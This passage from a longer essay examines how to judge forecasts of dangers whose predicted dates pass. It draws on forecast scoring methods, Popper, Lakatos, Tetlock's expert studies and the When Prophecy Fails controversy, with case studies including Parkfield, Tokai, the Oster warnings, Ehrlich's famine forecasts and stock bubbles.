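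For long forecasts, the remedy can mean a long wait. In 2008 the U.S. Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on the many other places with a low probability, which have had no earthquake but could still have one by 2038. Lehmann suggests that forecasters give a probability for each year instead, as A, B and C did, so that we could score the forecast at any time. If they don't, we can assume that the risk is the same every year and work out what the 30-year figure implies for the years so far.

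Lehmann also describes a problem that no filter can remove. A forecaster who gives a high chance of an early event gets the points sooner if it happens. Someone impatient for a good score may therefore overstate the near-term risk, which would make the forecasts themselves wrong.

This bias favours people who warn of dangers, because it makes their probabilities look too low. It is the opposite of the bias that makes the forecast dates of dangers that have not yet happened all seem to move later.

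### The right storm at the wrong hour

Suppose a meteorologist predicts that a storm will hit a town between 3 and 4 pm, and it arrives between 5 and 6. Hourly scoring counts a false alarm at 3 and a miss at 5. A colleague who predicted a dry day gets only the miss, and so scores better than the meteorologist who predicted the storm but was two hours off. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It also occurs when a forecast correctly predicts a storm but puts it in the wrong place, and it can make a detailed weather model look worse than a coarse one that predicts a little rain everywhere.

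Meteorologists have several ways to avoid this problem. Neighbourhood methods compare the number of stormy hours forecast within a wider window with the number that occurred. Between noon and 6 pm, the forecast and the weather each had one stormy hour in six, so they agree. The checker repeats this with windows of different widths to find out how precise the forecast was. A forecaster can't get a good score by predicting storms all day, because six stormy hours in the forecast wouldn't match one in the weather. Other methods pair each predicted storm with a real one and report the errors in time, place and strength separately, or measure how far the predicted storm would have to move to match the real one.

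The CRPS solves the problem for forecasts of when a single event will arrive. The meteorologist who was off by two hours gets a penalty of two hours. If the check runs until midnight, the colleague who predicted no storm gets a penalty of about seven hours.

Taggart and colleagues used this kind of score for winds above 15 knots in Botany Bay, Sydney, which are dangerous for small boats. Each forecast covers 18 hours. On one day in January 2023, the weather model predicted such winds 15.35 hours into the period, but they arrived after 5.35 hours. The penalty was 10 hours, compared with 12.65 for a forecast of no strong wind. Over 2023 the average penalty was 6.56 hours. Taggart and colleagues then used that year's errors to correct the model and to replace its single time with a range. For 2024, this cut the average penalty from 6.02 hours to 2.66. They had plenty of errors to learn from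 because strong winds arrived on 73% of days in 2023.

Someone who warns that a dam will break in year 5 is penalized twice if it breaks in year 12, once for the false alarm and once for missing the actual break. It is reasonable to allow some error in timing, but both sides have to agree in advance on how much, since any date is close enough if the window is wide enough. The right amount also depends on what the forecast is for. A two-hour error that would matter a great deal to a pilot may not matter to a farmer bringing in hay.

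### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Nobody knows very well how accurate long-range forecasts of timing are. In 2019 a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that the organisation could learn little from past forecasts, mainly because of how people had made and recorded them.

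Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That was right if "wide access" means thousands of users, but decades too early if it means billions. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

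Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%. There is also usually no baseline for comparison. A forecaster can build an excellent record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. To know whether long-range forecasters have any skill, we would need to see how a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, would have done on the same questions. Open Philanthropy adds that the forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because as far as it could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises went back to check the forecasts.

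The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts carefully worded political questions. Some looked ten or 25 years ahead, such as whether a country would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had. His "long-term" forecasts usually looked three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance at longer horizons, but Open Philanthropy found that the drop was smaller than people often suggest when they cite this work as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Tetlock's later and better-known Good Judgment Project mostly used questions with horizons of one to six months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts made decades ahead.

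A researcher who collects hundreds of 20-year forecasts today has to wait 20 years to score them all. One war or pandemic could upset many of them at once, leaving far fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. The researcher can score the forecasts early if they include yearly probabilities, but early scores test only the early years, and a forecaster who predicts the next two years well may not do as well on the twentieth.

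## The defence "right about the danger, wrong about the date"

When a predicted date passes uneventfully, the forecaster can reply that the danger was real and only the date was wrong. People have offered this timing defence for Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts and for forecasts about AI. It is sometimes true, as it was for the hospice doctors, who misjudged the dates but not the illness. But an engineer who saw a fault where there was none can make the same reply. If we always judge the danger separately from the date, a critic may fairly ask whether any warning can ever be proved wrong.

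### A claim that no quiet year can refute

The critic first objects on logical grounds. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. A statement that something exists, with no limit on where or when, rules out nothing. "The dam will break some day" is such a statement. A break would prove it, but any number of years without one could not refute it, because the dam could still break later.

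A deadline makes the forecast possible to refute. "The dam will break within 20 years" is false if the dam is still standing at the end of year 20. Without a deadline, the forecast that the dam will break "some day" can't be refuted, however many years pass without a break. The sceptic's claim that the dam will never break could be refuted by a break tomorrow, although no number of years without one could prove it.

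A claim that nobody can refute may still be true. "Everyone now alive will die some day" has no deadline, and we believe it because of billions of earlier deaths and what we know about ageing. An undated claim needs evidence of that sort because it has no track record of predictions that we could check.

Popper's point also needs some adjustment for forecasts that give probabilities. The engineer's 70% is compatible with both a break and no break, so neither outcome can strictly refute it. Quiet years can still lower it, by the updating formula, if the engineer has said how the probability is spread over time. Someone who says only "some day" hasn't said this, so nobody can work out how much ten quiet years should lower the probability, and the claim can be neither refuted nor gradually weakened.

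### Repairs that predict something new

Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failed prediction, and that they are often right not to. They keep the central idea and change one of the assumptions around it. Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a series of theories that share a central idea. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away each failure after it happens.

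Suppose two engineers both said that a dam would break by year 10. It is still standing, and both now say they were wrong only about the date. The first says that the rock must be harder than it appeared in the survey. If so, fresh samples should be harder too, and the fault should have widened more slowly than was assumed in the original report. The owner can have both checked within a month, and the results could prove this explanation wrong. The second engineer says that these things always take longer than people expect. That is consistent with a break in year 11, a break in year 60 or no break at all, so it gives the owner nothing to check.

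Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme could go on failing before its supporters should give up. He thought they could reasonably stay with it as long as they didn't deny its poor record. That seems fair for scientists, who are mostly risking their own careers, but less satisfactory for a warning, because other people have to pay for the precautions. *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) argues that Popper, Lakatos and other philosophers paid too little attention to the opportunity cost of ignoring findings that refute a theory. For example, a town that spends another decade preparing for the collapse of a sound dam can't spend that money on a bridge that is about to fall.

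### What experts did when they were wrong

The best evidence on how experts react to a missed forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested political experts' long-range forecasts. He wrote about their excuses in papers from 1998 and 1999 and in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The 1998 paper is subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", as listed in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*.

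Tetlock spent two decades questioning hundreds of experts, according to *Tackling Tetlock*, a blog post about his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. For each question they divided ten points among three outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. The outcomes might be, for example, that a government would lose its position at the next election, keep it or strengthen it. On average the experts barely beat a "chimp" that gave every outcome the same chance.

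How the experts thought mattered more than what they believed. Tetlock's "hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, while his "foxes" drew on many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes forecast better and changed their minds more when they were wrong. Tetlock compared how far each group changed its beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule required. After a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct one, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

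The difference accumulates over successive forecasts. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives an event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. The event doesn't happen. Later the expert makes a second forecast with the same probabilities, and this time the event happens.

| Expert's belief in the theory | At the start | After the wrong forecast | After the correct forecast that follows |
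|---|---|---|---|
| As Bayes' rule requires | 80% | 36% | 63% |
| Moving as far as the average fox | 80% | 54% | 69% |
| Moving as far as the average hedgehog | 80% | 72% | 85% |

The hedgehog has been wrong once and right once, and is now more confident than at the start. Some of the real hedgehogs even became more confident immediately after a wrong forecast.

LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, lists seven defences that the experts used. Here they are with examples from the dam:

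| Defence | What the engineer might say of a dam that is still standing | What the owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "I assumed a full reservoir, and you lowered the water." | Whether the report stated that assumption |
| Something unlikely intervened | "A freak drought emptied the reservoir." | How often such droughts happen |
| It was a close call | "It nearly broke in the flood of year 12." | What damage the flood did |
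| The forecast was right, but at the wrong time | "It will break yet." | Whether the fault is still widening |
| Nobody can predict the future | "Dams are too complicated to forecast." | Whether the engineer said so beforehand |
| It was the right mistake | "Better a needless warning than a drowned valley." | What the warning cost |
| It was bad luck | "I did say there was a 30% chance it would survive." | How the engineer's other forecasts turned out |

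Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did. Any of the seven can be true. The timing defence is unusual because people who use it still want others to act on the warning. An engineer who blames bad luck can admit that the dam is probably safe, but one who says it will still break wants people to stay out of the valley.

Tetlock tested the experts' defence by giving partial credit for forecasts they claimed were near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments brought them level with the foxes. Some of the defences may therefore have been correct, but not enough to account for the hedgehogs' worse record.

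Some hedgehogs objected that the questions covered too short a period. They said they could see irreversible trends and the long run would prove them right, even if particular events were hard to predict. Tetlock replied that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading. If ten experts expect ten incompatible futures, at least nine will be wrong however much time they are given.

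Their objection also implies that hedgehogs should do better over longer periods, but LeCompte reports that they were notably weak at long-term forecasts in their own fields. However, the long-term forecasts Tetlock studied mostly covered only a few years, so this is poor evidence about someone who claims to see a century-long trend.

The survey may have made the experts look worse than they are. Collins points out that it had no serious stakes and that they probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. An expert who had spent years on a single warning might have better reasons for standing by it, but would also have more to lose by giving it up.

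### A failed prophecy and the book about it

People who think a missed date only makes believers more stubborn usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book is about Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed beings from space sent her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

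No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. She and her followers arranged to sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping that the saucers would come late. So they used the "wrong about the date" defence for the rescue, but not for the flood, which they claimed had been averted.

According to the book, the believers mostly turned reporters away before the 21st but sought them out afterwards, surer than ever. Festinger used the case as a leading example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they see. He thought believers could ease this discomfort by persuading other people to believe too.

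In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' own notes, some newly unsealed, and concluded that its main claims were false. The group had been looking for converts long before the date. The book says that not one of more than 50 editors and publishers printed a letter about the prophecy from Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September 1954. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself wrote of "a great deal of proselytizing". If the group was already seeking converts, its talks with reporters after the prophecy failed don't show that the failure made it start recruiting.

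Kelly also found that the observers had helped cause the events they were observing. The believers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out and told Laughead that he was losing his faith. Laughead responded with a passionate speech about holding on. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and started writing. She wrote the message saying that the flood had been called off.

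The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy. Festinger's own accounts differ on how strong the belief had been. The 1956 book describes only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where Laughead lived, as heavily committed. A year later Festinger wrote that the 25 to 30 members of Martin's group had "believed completely" in her messages.

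Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and Riecken is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His evidence that belief died is less direct. Martin's later silence shows that she stopped promoting the prophecy, but she may still have believed it privately. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Laughead's comment to the same magazine, that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, could be a retreat, as Kelly thinks, or a way to save the prophecy by changing what it meant.

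Some of the original finding survives. Kelly accepts that members kept up the belief for a few days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. Within two years of the failed flood prediction, Martin was telling a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She seems to have given up dates more readily than her belief in the messages that had supplied them.

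Later studies of other groups give little support to the idea that a failed prediction produces a burst of recruiting. Kelly cites a study of a Pentecostal group in 1962 that found no such burst, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses that found less recruiting after a failed date. The Witnesses have still outlived several such dates, and some scholars of religion hold that movements usually survive them. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find. J. Gordon Melton's influential review used five groups as examples of survival, but by Kelly's account two of them fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of a fourth.

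People still disagree about how much this matters for psychology in general. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, which SocraticGadfly (2025) quotes, reports that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older research. Briefly's *Cognitive dissonance and journalism* quotes a defender of the theory who says that many later experiments support it, and that Festinger's team never claimed belief always grows after a failure but set out five conditions under which it would. A reader commenting on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, mischievously remarks that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a prediction, saw it fail, and went on to convert most of their profession.

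Kelly's paper removes the most famous reason for treating a forecaster's persistence as a sign of delusion. Some people do hold on to a belief that has failed, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did, but we can't tell from persistence alone whether a forecaster is deluded or has good evidence that the event is still coming.

### Telling a fair timing defence from an excuse

We can judge a timing defence better by looking at what the forecaster said before the date and does after it. The tests below can't establish that a danger is real. A forecaster who passes all of them can reasonably keep believing in the danger, but only at whatever lower probability the evidence now supports.

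**The defence is more credible if the forecaster stated the uncertainty about the date beforehand.** Suppose an engineer is 70% confident that a dam is dangerous, and ten years pass without a failure. If the engineer had said that a dangerous dam would have a 95% chance of failing within those years, that confidence should fall to 10%. If the engineer had said 50%, it should fall only to 54%. An engineer who gave the first forecast and now claims to have meant the second gains 44 percentage points of confidence without any new evidence about the dam.

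The broad forecast would have scored worse than the narrow one if the dam had broken early, and this engineer never accepted that risk. Suppose each forecast spread its probability for the first ten years evenly across those years, and the dam had broken in year 5. The narrow forecast would have given that year almost twice the probability, and so earned a better score. Someone who can choose between the two afterwards gets the better score if the break comes early and the better excuse if it doesn't. The uncertainty needs to be in writing because we can't rely on what forecasters remember having meant. Tetlock's experts tended to recall their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

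**Signs that the mechanism predicts have appeared.** If the break is merely late, the rock should already show signs of change. Suppose 80% of the dams that are going to break show new cracks by year 10, compared with 20% of those that never will. After ten years without a break, the engineer's probability that the dam will break has fallen from 70% to 54%. It should rise to 82% if inspectors find new cracks and fall to 23% if they find none. A forecaster who would have cited cracks as support has to lower the estimate if there aren't any.

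The forecaster should name the warning sign before anyone looks for it, since an old dam always has something wrong with it. LeCompte reports that all of Tetlock's experts, and hedgehogs especially, held evidence that supported their views to a lower standard than evidence that didn't. The sign must also be rarer in safe dams than in dangerous ones. If damp patches are equally common in both, we learn nothing about the danger from finding one.

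A detailed story about how the break could still happen isn't a sign either, although it can feel like one. Tetlock asked some experts to consider the possible break-up of Canada as a set of separate scenarios. Their probabilities, which had added up to 1 for the simple question, now added up to 1.58 on average. The foxes did worst, at 2.09. Imagining more ways for an event to happen made the experts think it was more likely, though they had learned nothing new about Canada.

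**The forecaster says what evidence would lower their probability that the disaster will ever happen.** This answers Popper most directly. Evidence can count against "The dam will break some day" if the engineer adds, "but if the fault doesn't widen in the next five years, I'll put the chance at 20%." The condition has to be something that could plausibly happen, unlike the fault disappearing, and that people could observe without waiting for the dam to break.

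Forecasters who can't think of any such condition are treating the danger as certain, and should ask themselves why. In his speech to Riecken, Laughead said, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." He had lost his job over the prophecy and said he had given up just about everything. All of this would have been true even if no flood was coming, so it was not evidence for one.

**Belief in the danger fell by as much as the old forecast required.** Forecasters often announce a new date without lowering their estimate of the danger. Suppose the engineer thought there was a 10% chance that a break, if it happened, would come after year 20. If the dam is still standing at the end of year 20, the engineer's 70% estimate that it will ever break should fall to 19%. An engineer who updated only as much as the average hedgehog would still say 60%. If the dam also outlasts a second 20-year deadline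 set on the same terms, the estimate should fall from 19% to about 2%.

Good evidence can offset some of this. New cracks as telling as those in the earlier example would raise the 19% to 48%. An engineer who says 48% for that reason has a fair defence, even though the date was badly wrong. But the engineer should report both the fall from 70% to 19% and the rise to 48%. If the engineer mentions only the cracks, listeners will revise upward from the original 70% and become more worried than the evidence justifies.

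**The forecaster makes the same allowance for opponents.** Tetlock's experts often said that their near misses shouldn't count against them, but Collins reports that almost none of them said the same of a rival's. Sceptics get dates wrong too. Suppose one engineer says that a dam will break in year 10, another says that it is safe until year 15, and it breaks in year 12. If we excuse errors of up to five years, both were right, so we can't tell whom to trust, and the engineer who asked for the allowance can't claim victory.

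Critics have to follow the same rule. If a sceptic predicts that a new technology will make the dam unnecessary by year 10, and in year 10 says the technology is only a little late, the sceptic can't also treat the engineer's missed date as proof that there was never a fault.

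## Failed dates in earthquakes, war, population, markets and computing

With an invented dam, we can decide what was wrong with the rock, but people who live with a real warning have to judge it on the day the date passes, before they know how things will turn out. The seven warnings below had very different outcomes, and for each we focus on what a careful observer should have believed at the time.

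### Parkfield: an earthquake that came late

Parkfield is a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck it in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985) used this record in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* to forecast the next one for about January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years either side, so they expected it before 1993.

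Bakun and Lindh's model assumed that plate movement loads the fault at a constant rate, that the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit, and that every earthquake releases the same amount of stress. The 1934 earthquake didn't fit, because it came about a decade early. Bakun and Lindh proposed that a foreshock had set it off before the stress reached the limit, and they left the 1934 earthquake out when they calculated the next date. Their model allowed for an occasional early earthquake but not for a late one.

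Leaving out the 1934 earthquake made the forecast look much more precise. The five intervals between earthquakes were roughly 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about seven years. If we keep all five and assume a bell-shaped distribution, the 95% range for the next earthquake extends to about 2010.

In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh call the significance of their range "extremely limited" because it rests on so few earthquakes. The same note gives another estimate, a 67% chance by the spring of 1993, compared with 31% if earthquakes at Parkfield struck at random. But the 95% figure was the one that spread. According to USGS's *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), the Parkfield prediction was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council had approved. By 1988 the headline of the Los Angeles Times'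 *A 6.0 Prediction for Parkfield* read "Experts Say Major Quake Will Hit Town By 1993".

The federal and state governments each spent $1 million to begin filling the area with instruments. In October 1992 a small earthquake set off the highest level of alert, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. It didn't come, and neither did any other before the end of the year.

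Suppose an observer had been choosing between the regular model and the view that earthquakes at Parkfield strike at random. How far the quiet years should have lowered belief in the regular model depends on which of its two probabilities the observer had used:

| Chance of an earthquake before 1993 under the regular model | New belief in the model if it was 50% | New belief in the model if it was 90% |
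|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in the headline forecast | 7% | 39% |
| 67%, as in the note | 32% | 81% |

The danger was hardly in doubt. The plates were still moving, and about as much strain had built up as the 1966 earthquake had released. USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, a review by outside experts, judged the model too simple and said that the forecast should have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong. It still put the chance of an earthquake at about 10% a year, higher than for any other identified place in the United States.

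The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, nearly 17 years after the central date. The revised estimate of 10% a year, counted from the start of 1993, gave a 29% chance that the earthquake would come no earlier than it did, so the delay should not have surprised anyone who had accepted that estimate. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* explains the missed date as the 5% outcome occurring despite the 95% forecast. That could be true, but anyone who beforehand thought there was a serious chance that the earthquakes came at random should have thought it more likely that the 95% was wrong.

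Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake differed from the one in the forecast, rather than being the same earthquake arriving late, and that a similar one was reasonably likely to occur by chance. CISN, California's seismic network, notes that the 2004 earthquake broke the fault from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to those of 1922, 1934 and 1966. It also had no foreshocks, unlike those of 1934 and 1966. Jackson and Kagan seem right about the model, which predicted a repeat of a particular earthquake. But the warning would still have been useful to a resident who only wanted to know whether to bolt the house to its foundations.

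### Tokai: a danger without a date

The Parkfield instruments, one of the densest networks in the world, recorded no obvious warning signs before the 2004 earthquake. That was discouraging for Japan, which had spent decades preparing to detect such signs.

In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 under Suruga Bay, in the Tokai region southwest of Tokyo. Great earthquakes had broken the plate boundary there in 1707 and 1854. The neighbouring sections broke in 1944 and 1946, but the Suruga section did not, so it had been gathering strain for more than 120 years. Ishibashi said that an earthquake could come at any time, but he gave no date or probability.

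The government responded as if the earthquake were close and scientists could predict it hours or days ahead. Under a 1978 law, the meteorological agency watched the region around the clock for a slow slip that might precede the earthquake. If instruments detected one, a panel of six seismologists would advise the prime minister, who could issue a warning that would stop trains and close banks.

That assumption had far weaker support than the danger did. A single survey gave some evidence that the ground had tilted just before the 1944 earthquake. Instruments later recorded no clear slip of the required kind before great earthquakes off northern Japan in 2003 and 2011. In 2017 the government accepted that scientists could not predict the Tokai earthquake with the certainty the system needed. The agency now announces when the chance of a great earthquake seems higher than usual along the Nankai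 Trough, the longer plate boundary that includes Suruga Bay. It issued its first such advisory in August 2024 and lifted it after a week without a great earthquake.

After 41 quiet years, Japan gave up the short-term prediction but kept the warning. Suppose one person had taken Ishibashi to mean a 5% chance of an earthquake each year, and another a 2% chance. The probability of 41 quiet years is 12% at the higher rate and 44% at the lower one, so the wait favoured the lower rate by between three and four to one. This counts against the urgency felt in 1978, but hardly at all against the existence of the danger.

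Alternatively, the Suruga section may never break alone. In 1707 and 1854 it broke with its neighbours or within about a day of them. If it can break only with them, the separate Tokai earthquake that the law was meant to prepare for may never happen, and the section will break in the next great earthquake along the whole trough. Government seismologists have assessed the trough as a whole since 2013. In 2025 they replaced their estimate of about an 80% chance within 30 years with two ranges from different models, one of 60% to 90% or more and the other of 20% to 50%. The plate movement is not in doubt, but the estimated probability still depends heavily on the model.

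Meanwhile, earthquakes killed more than 6,000 people around Kobe in 1995 and left more than 18,000 dead or missing in the northeast in 2011. The seismologist Robert Geller complained in *Nature* in 2011 that the deadliest recent earthquakes had struck places that official maps showed as relatively safe. The attention paid to Tokai may have made people in other regions feel safer than they were, which is a risk of treating one well-understood danger as the next to arrive. This doesn't show that Ishibashi was wrong about Suruga Bay.

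### Oster's warnings: dates that somebody kept changing

Wars differ from earthquakes in that governments plan them and can change their plans. During the first winter of the Second World War, Hans Oster, a colonel in German military intelligence who hated Hitler, repeatedly told his friend Bert Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, when Germany intended to attack in the west. Sas passed the warnings on.

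*Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster* (Tigchelaar, 2005) recounts how Oster told Sas on 7 November 1939 that the attack would come on the 12th. Sas took the night train to The Hague and told the prime minister, two other ministers and the commander-in-chief, General Reynders. He swore with two fingers raised that the attack would begin on the 12th, but they told him they didn't believe any of it. He then tried to see the queen, but Reynders had telephoned the palace to keep him out. When no attack came on the 12th, Sas lost all credibility.

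Oster's information had been true when he got it. Hitler had ordered the attack and then postponed it, as he did about nineteen times before May. The Dutch already had an example from August, when Sas had named the 25th as the date for the invasion of Poland. Hitler gave the order that afternoon and withdrew it a few hours later, and the invasion came on 1 September.

On 13 November, a careful official in The Hague should have been asking how often a genuine order of this kind would be carried out on time. Suppose the official had been 70% sure that Sas's source was genuine, and assumed that a false source's dates would never come true:

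| Chance that a genuine date is kept | Trust in the source after one missed date | Trust in the source after three missed dates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 54% | 23% |
| 10% | 68% | 63% |

The top row is close to how The Hague reacted. But a figure near 90% was hard to defend after August, and given the nineteen postponements, the bottom row turned out to be closer to the truth. Sas contributed to the problem by swearing to the date. If he had said that the order stood for the 12th but that Hitler might withdraw it again, he would have lost much less credibility when the day passed quietly.

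A British source had also given the same warning in November. In January a German aircraft carrying attack plans made a forced landing in Belgium, though Reynders thought the plans were a trick. The Hague tried to check on Sas, but did it poorly. Tigchelaar describes an official who travelled to Berlin to question Hermann Göring, who had no time for him. The official returned and reported that nothing was going on, which he had heard on the train.

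Then on 3 April 1940 Sas warned that Germany was about to invade Denmark and Norway, which it did on the 9th. A source meant to mislead the Dutch was unlikely to reveal a real invasion. If a genuine source had an 80% chance of producing such a warning and a false one had 5%, an official whose confidence that the source was genuine had fallen to 23% should now have been more than 80% sure of it.

On 9 May Oster told Sas that the attack would come the next morning. This time he checked in the evening that nobody had cancelled it. Sas telephoned The Hague, where an officer doubted the warning and rang back to confirm it. The Dutch high command put its forces on alert overnight, before the attack began at dawn, although Tigchelaar writes that the Dutch ignored all the warnings that spring.

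Oster could not have given The Hague a reliable date weeks ahead, because none existed, even in Hitler's headquarters. APuZ (1955), a German journal of politics and recent history, points out that nobody could have betrayed the date of 10 May before the 7th, since it had been neither set nor planned until then. The attack was also not inevitable. Oster was plotting to overthrow Hitler, and if a coup had succeeded, the invasion might never have come and Sas would probably be remembered as an alarmist.

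### Ehrlich's famines: a model that stopped working

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and later editions extended this to the 1980s. He gave no probability for this forecast, though he presented some more detailed scenarios as possibilities, not predictions.

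The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, which doubles it in 35 years. He argued that farmers in poor countries could not keep up, so either birth rates would fall or death rates would rise, and he thought it was already too late to prevent a large rise in death rates. He was especially gloomy about India, which he said could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.

Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people at most in the 1970s, and war or government policy caused much of the hunger. The world's death rate fell from roughly 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to roughly 10 in 1980. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, thanks to new varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. By 1980 the country had well over 150 million more people and was growing most of its own grain.

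Even if these new crops averted the famine, that does not make Ehrlich's warning right when he gave it, because he wrote that the famines would come whatever emergency programmes governments began. His case differs from that of an engineer who forecasts that a dam will fail and can fairly claim, after the owner repairs it and it survives, that the forecast assumed no repairs.

Ehrlich later offered other defences. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and Anne Ehrlich conceded that they had underestimated how far the new crops would spread. They also pointed to the many deaths from hunger and related diseases since 1968, and wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future. In a 2015 New York Times documentary, he gave a nearly pure version of the timing defence, saying that time means something very different to an ecologist than to an average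 person.

By the end of 1979, the two trends behind the case for famine, in population and in food, had both moved against the forecast. The population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and was falling, and food production per person was rising. A supporter could say that the collapse had only been postponed, because the population was still growing. But the case for famine had rested on those trends, just as the engineer who had only a record of the leak loses the case for a break once the leak stops growing.

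The evidence against Ehrlich's famine forecast has grown with time. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, to over eight billion, roughly the growth Ehrlich thought impossible to feed. Yet the average food supply per person is higher than it was in 1968, and population growth has fallen below 1% a year. A late earthquake is consistent with rising strain, but if the famine Ehrlich predicted were merely late, harvests per person should have been shrinking and death rates rising in the meantime.

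By 2009 the Ehrlichs had other concerns, including climate change, the loss of species and the exhaustion of groundwater. Some of these dangers may be serious, but each needs its own evidence. If a warmer climate caused a harvest to fail in 2050, that wouldn't confirm the forecast of famines in the 1970s, because the cause would be different.

Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 Simon let him and two colleagues choose five metals whose prices they expected to rise over ten years. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet is weak evidence against his forecast, although people often treat it as final proof. Metal prices swing a great deal, and he would have won the same bet in many other decades. The harvests and death rates are much better grounds for rejecting the forecast.

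### Price run-ups: a likely crash and an uncertain peak

People who warn of stock market bubbles usually wait a long time for prices to fall, and their reputations have suffered by then. The economist Eugene Fama has argued that the word "bubble" is meaningless unless someone can predict when the price will fall. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama*, using share prices in American industries since the 1920s.

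They looked for every case in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. There were 40. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% that began within the next two years. By this definition 21 of the 40 crashed and 19 didn't. The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Rise relative to the market over two years | Chance of a crash that begins within the next two years |
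|---|---|
| 50% | About 20% |
| 100% | About 53% |
| 150% | About 80% |

Fama was right that the average return after a run-up wasn't unusually low. The industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. But the chance of a crash was much higher than usual. Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more likely after run-ups in which prices were volatile, the rise was accelerating or companies were issuing many new shares.

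The peak was harder to place. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices went on rising for about six months on average after the run-up first met the definition, and gained another 30% or so. Take a share that stands at 100 when someone issues a warning, rises to 130 and then falls by 40%. It ends at 78. The person who gave the warning looks foolish for half a year and then turns out to have been right about the price. (What it costs to sell early is a separate matter, which comes later.)

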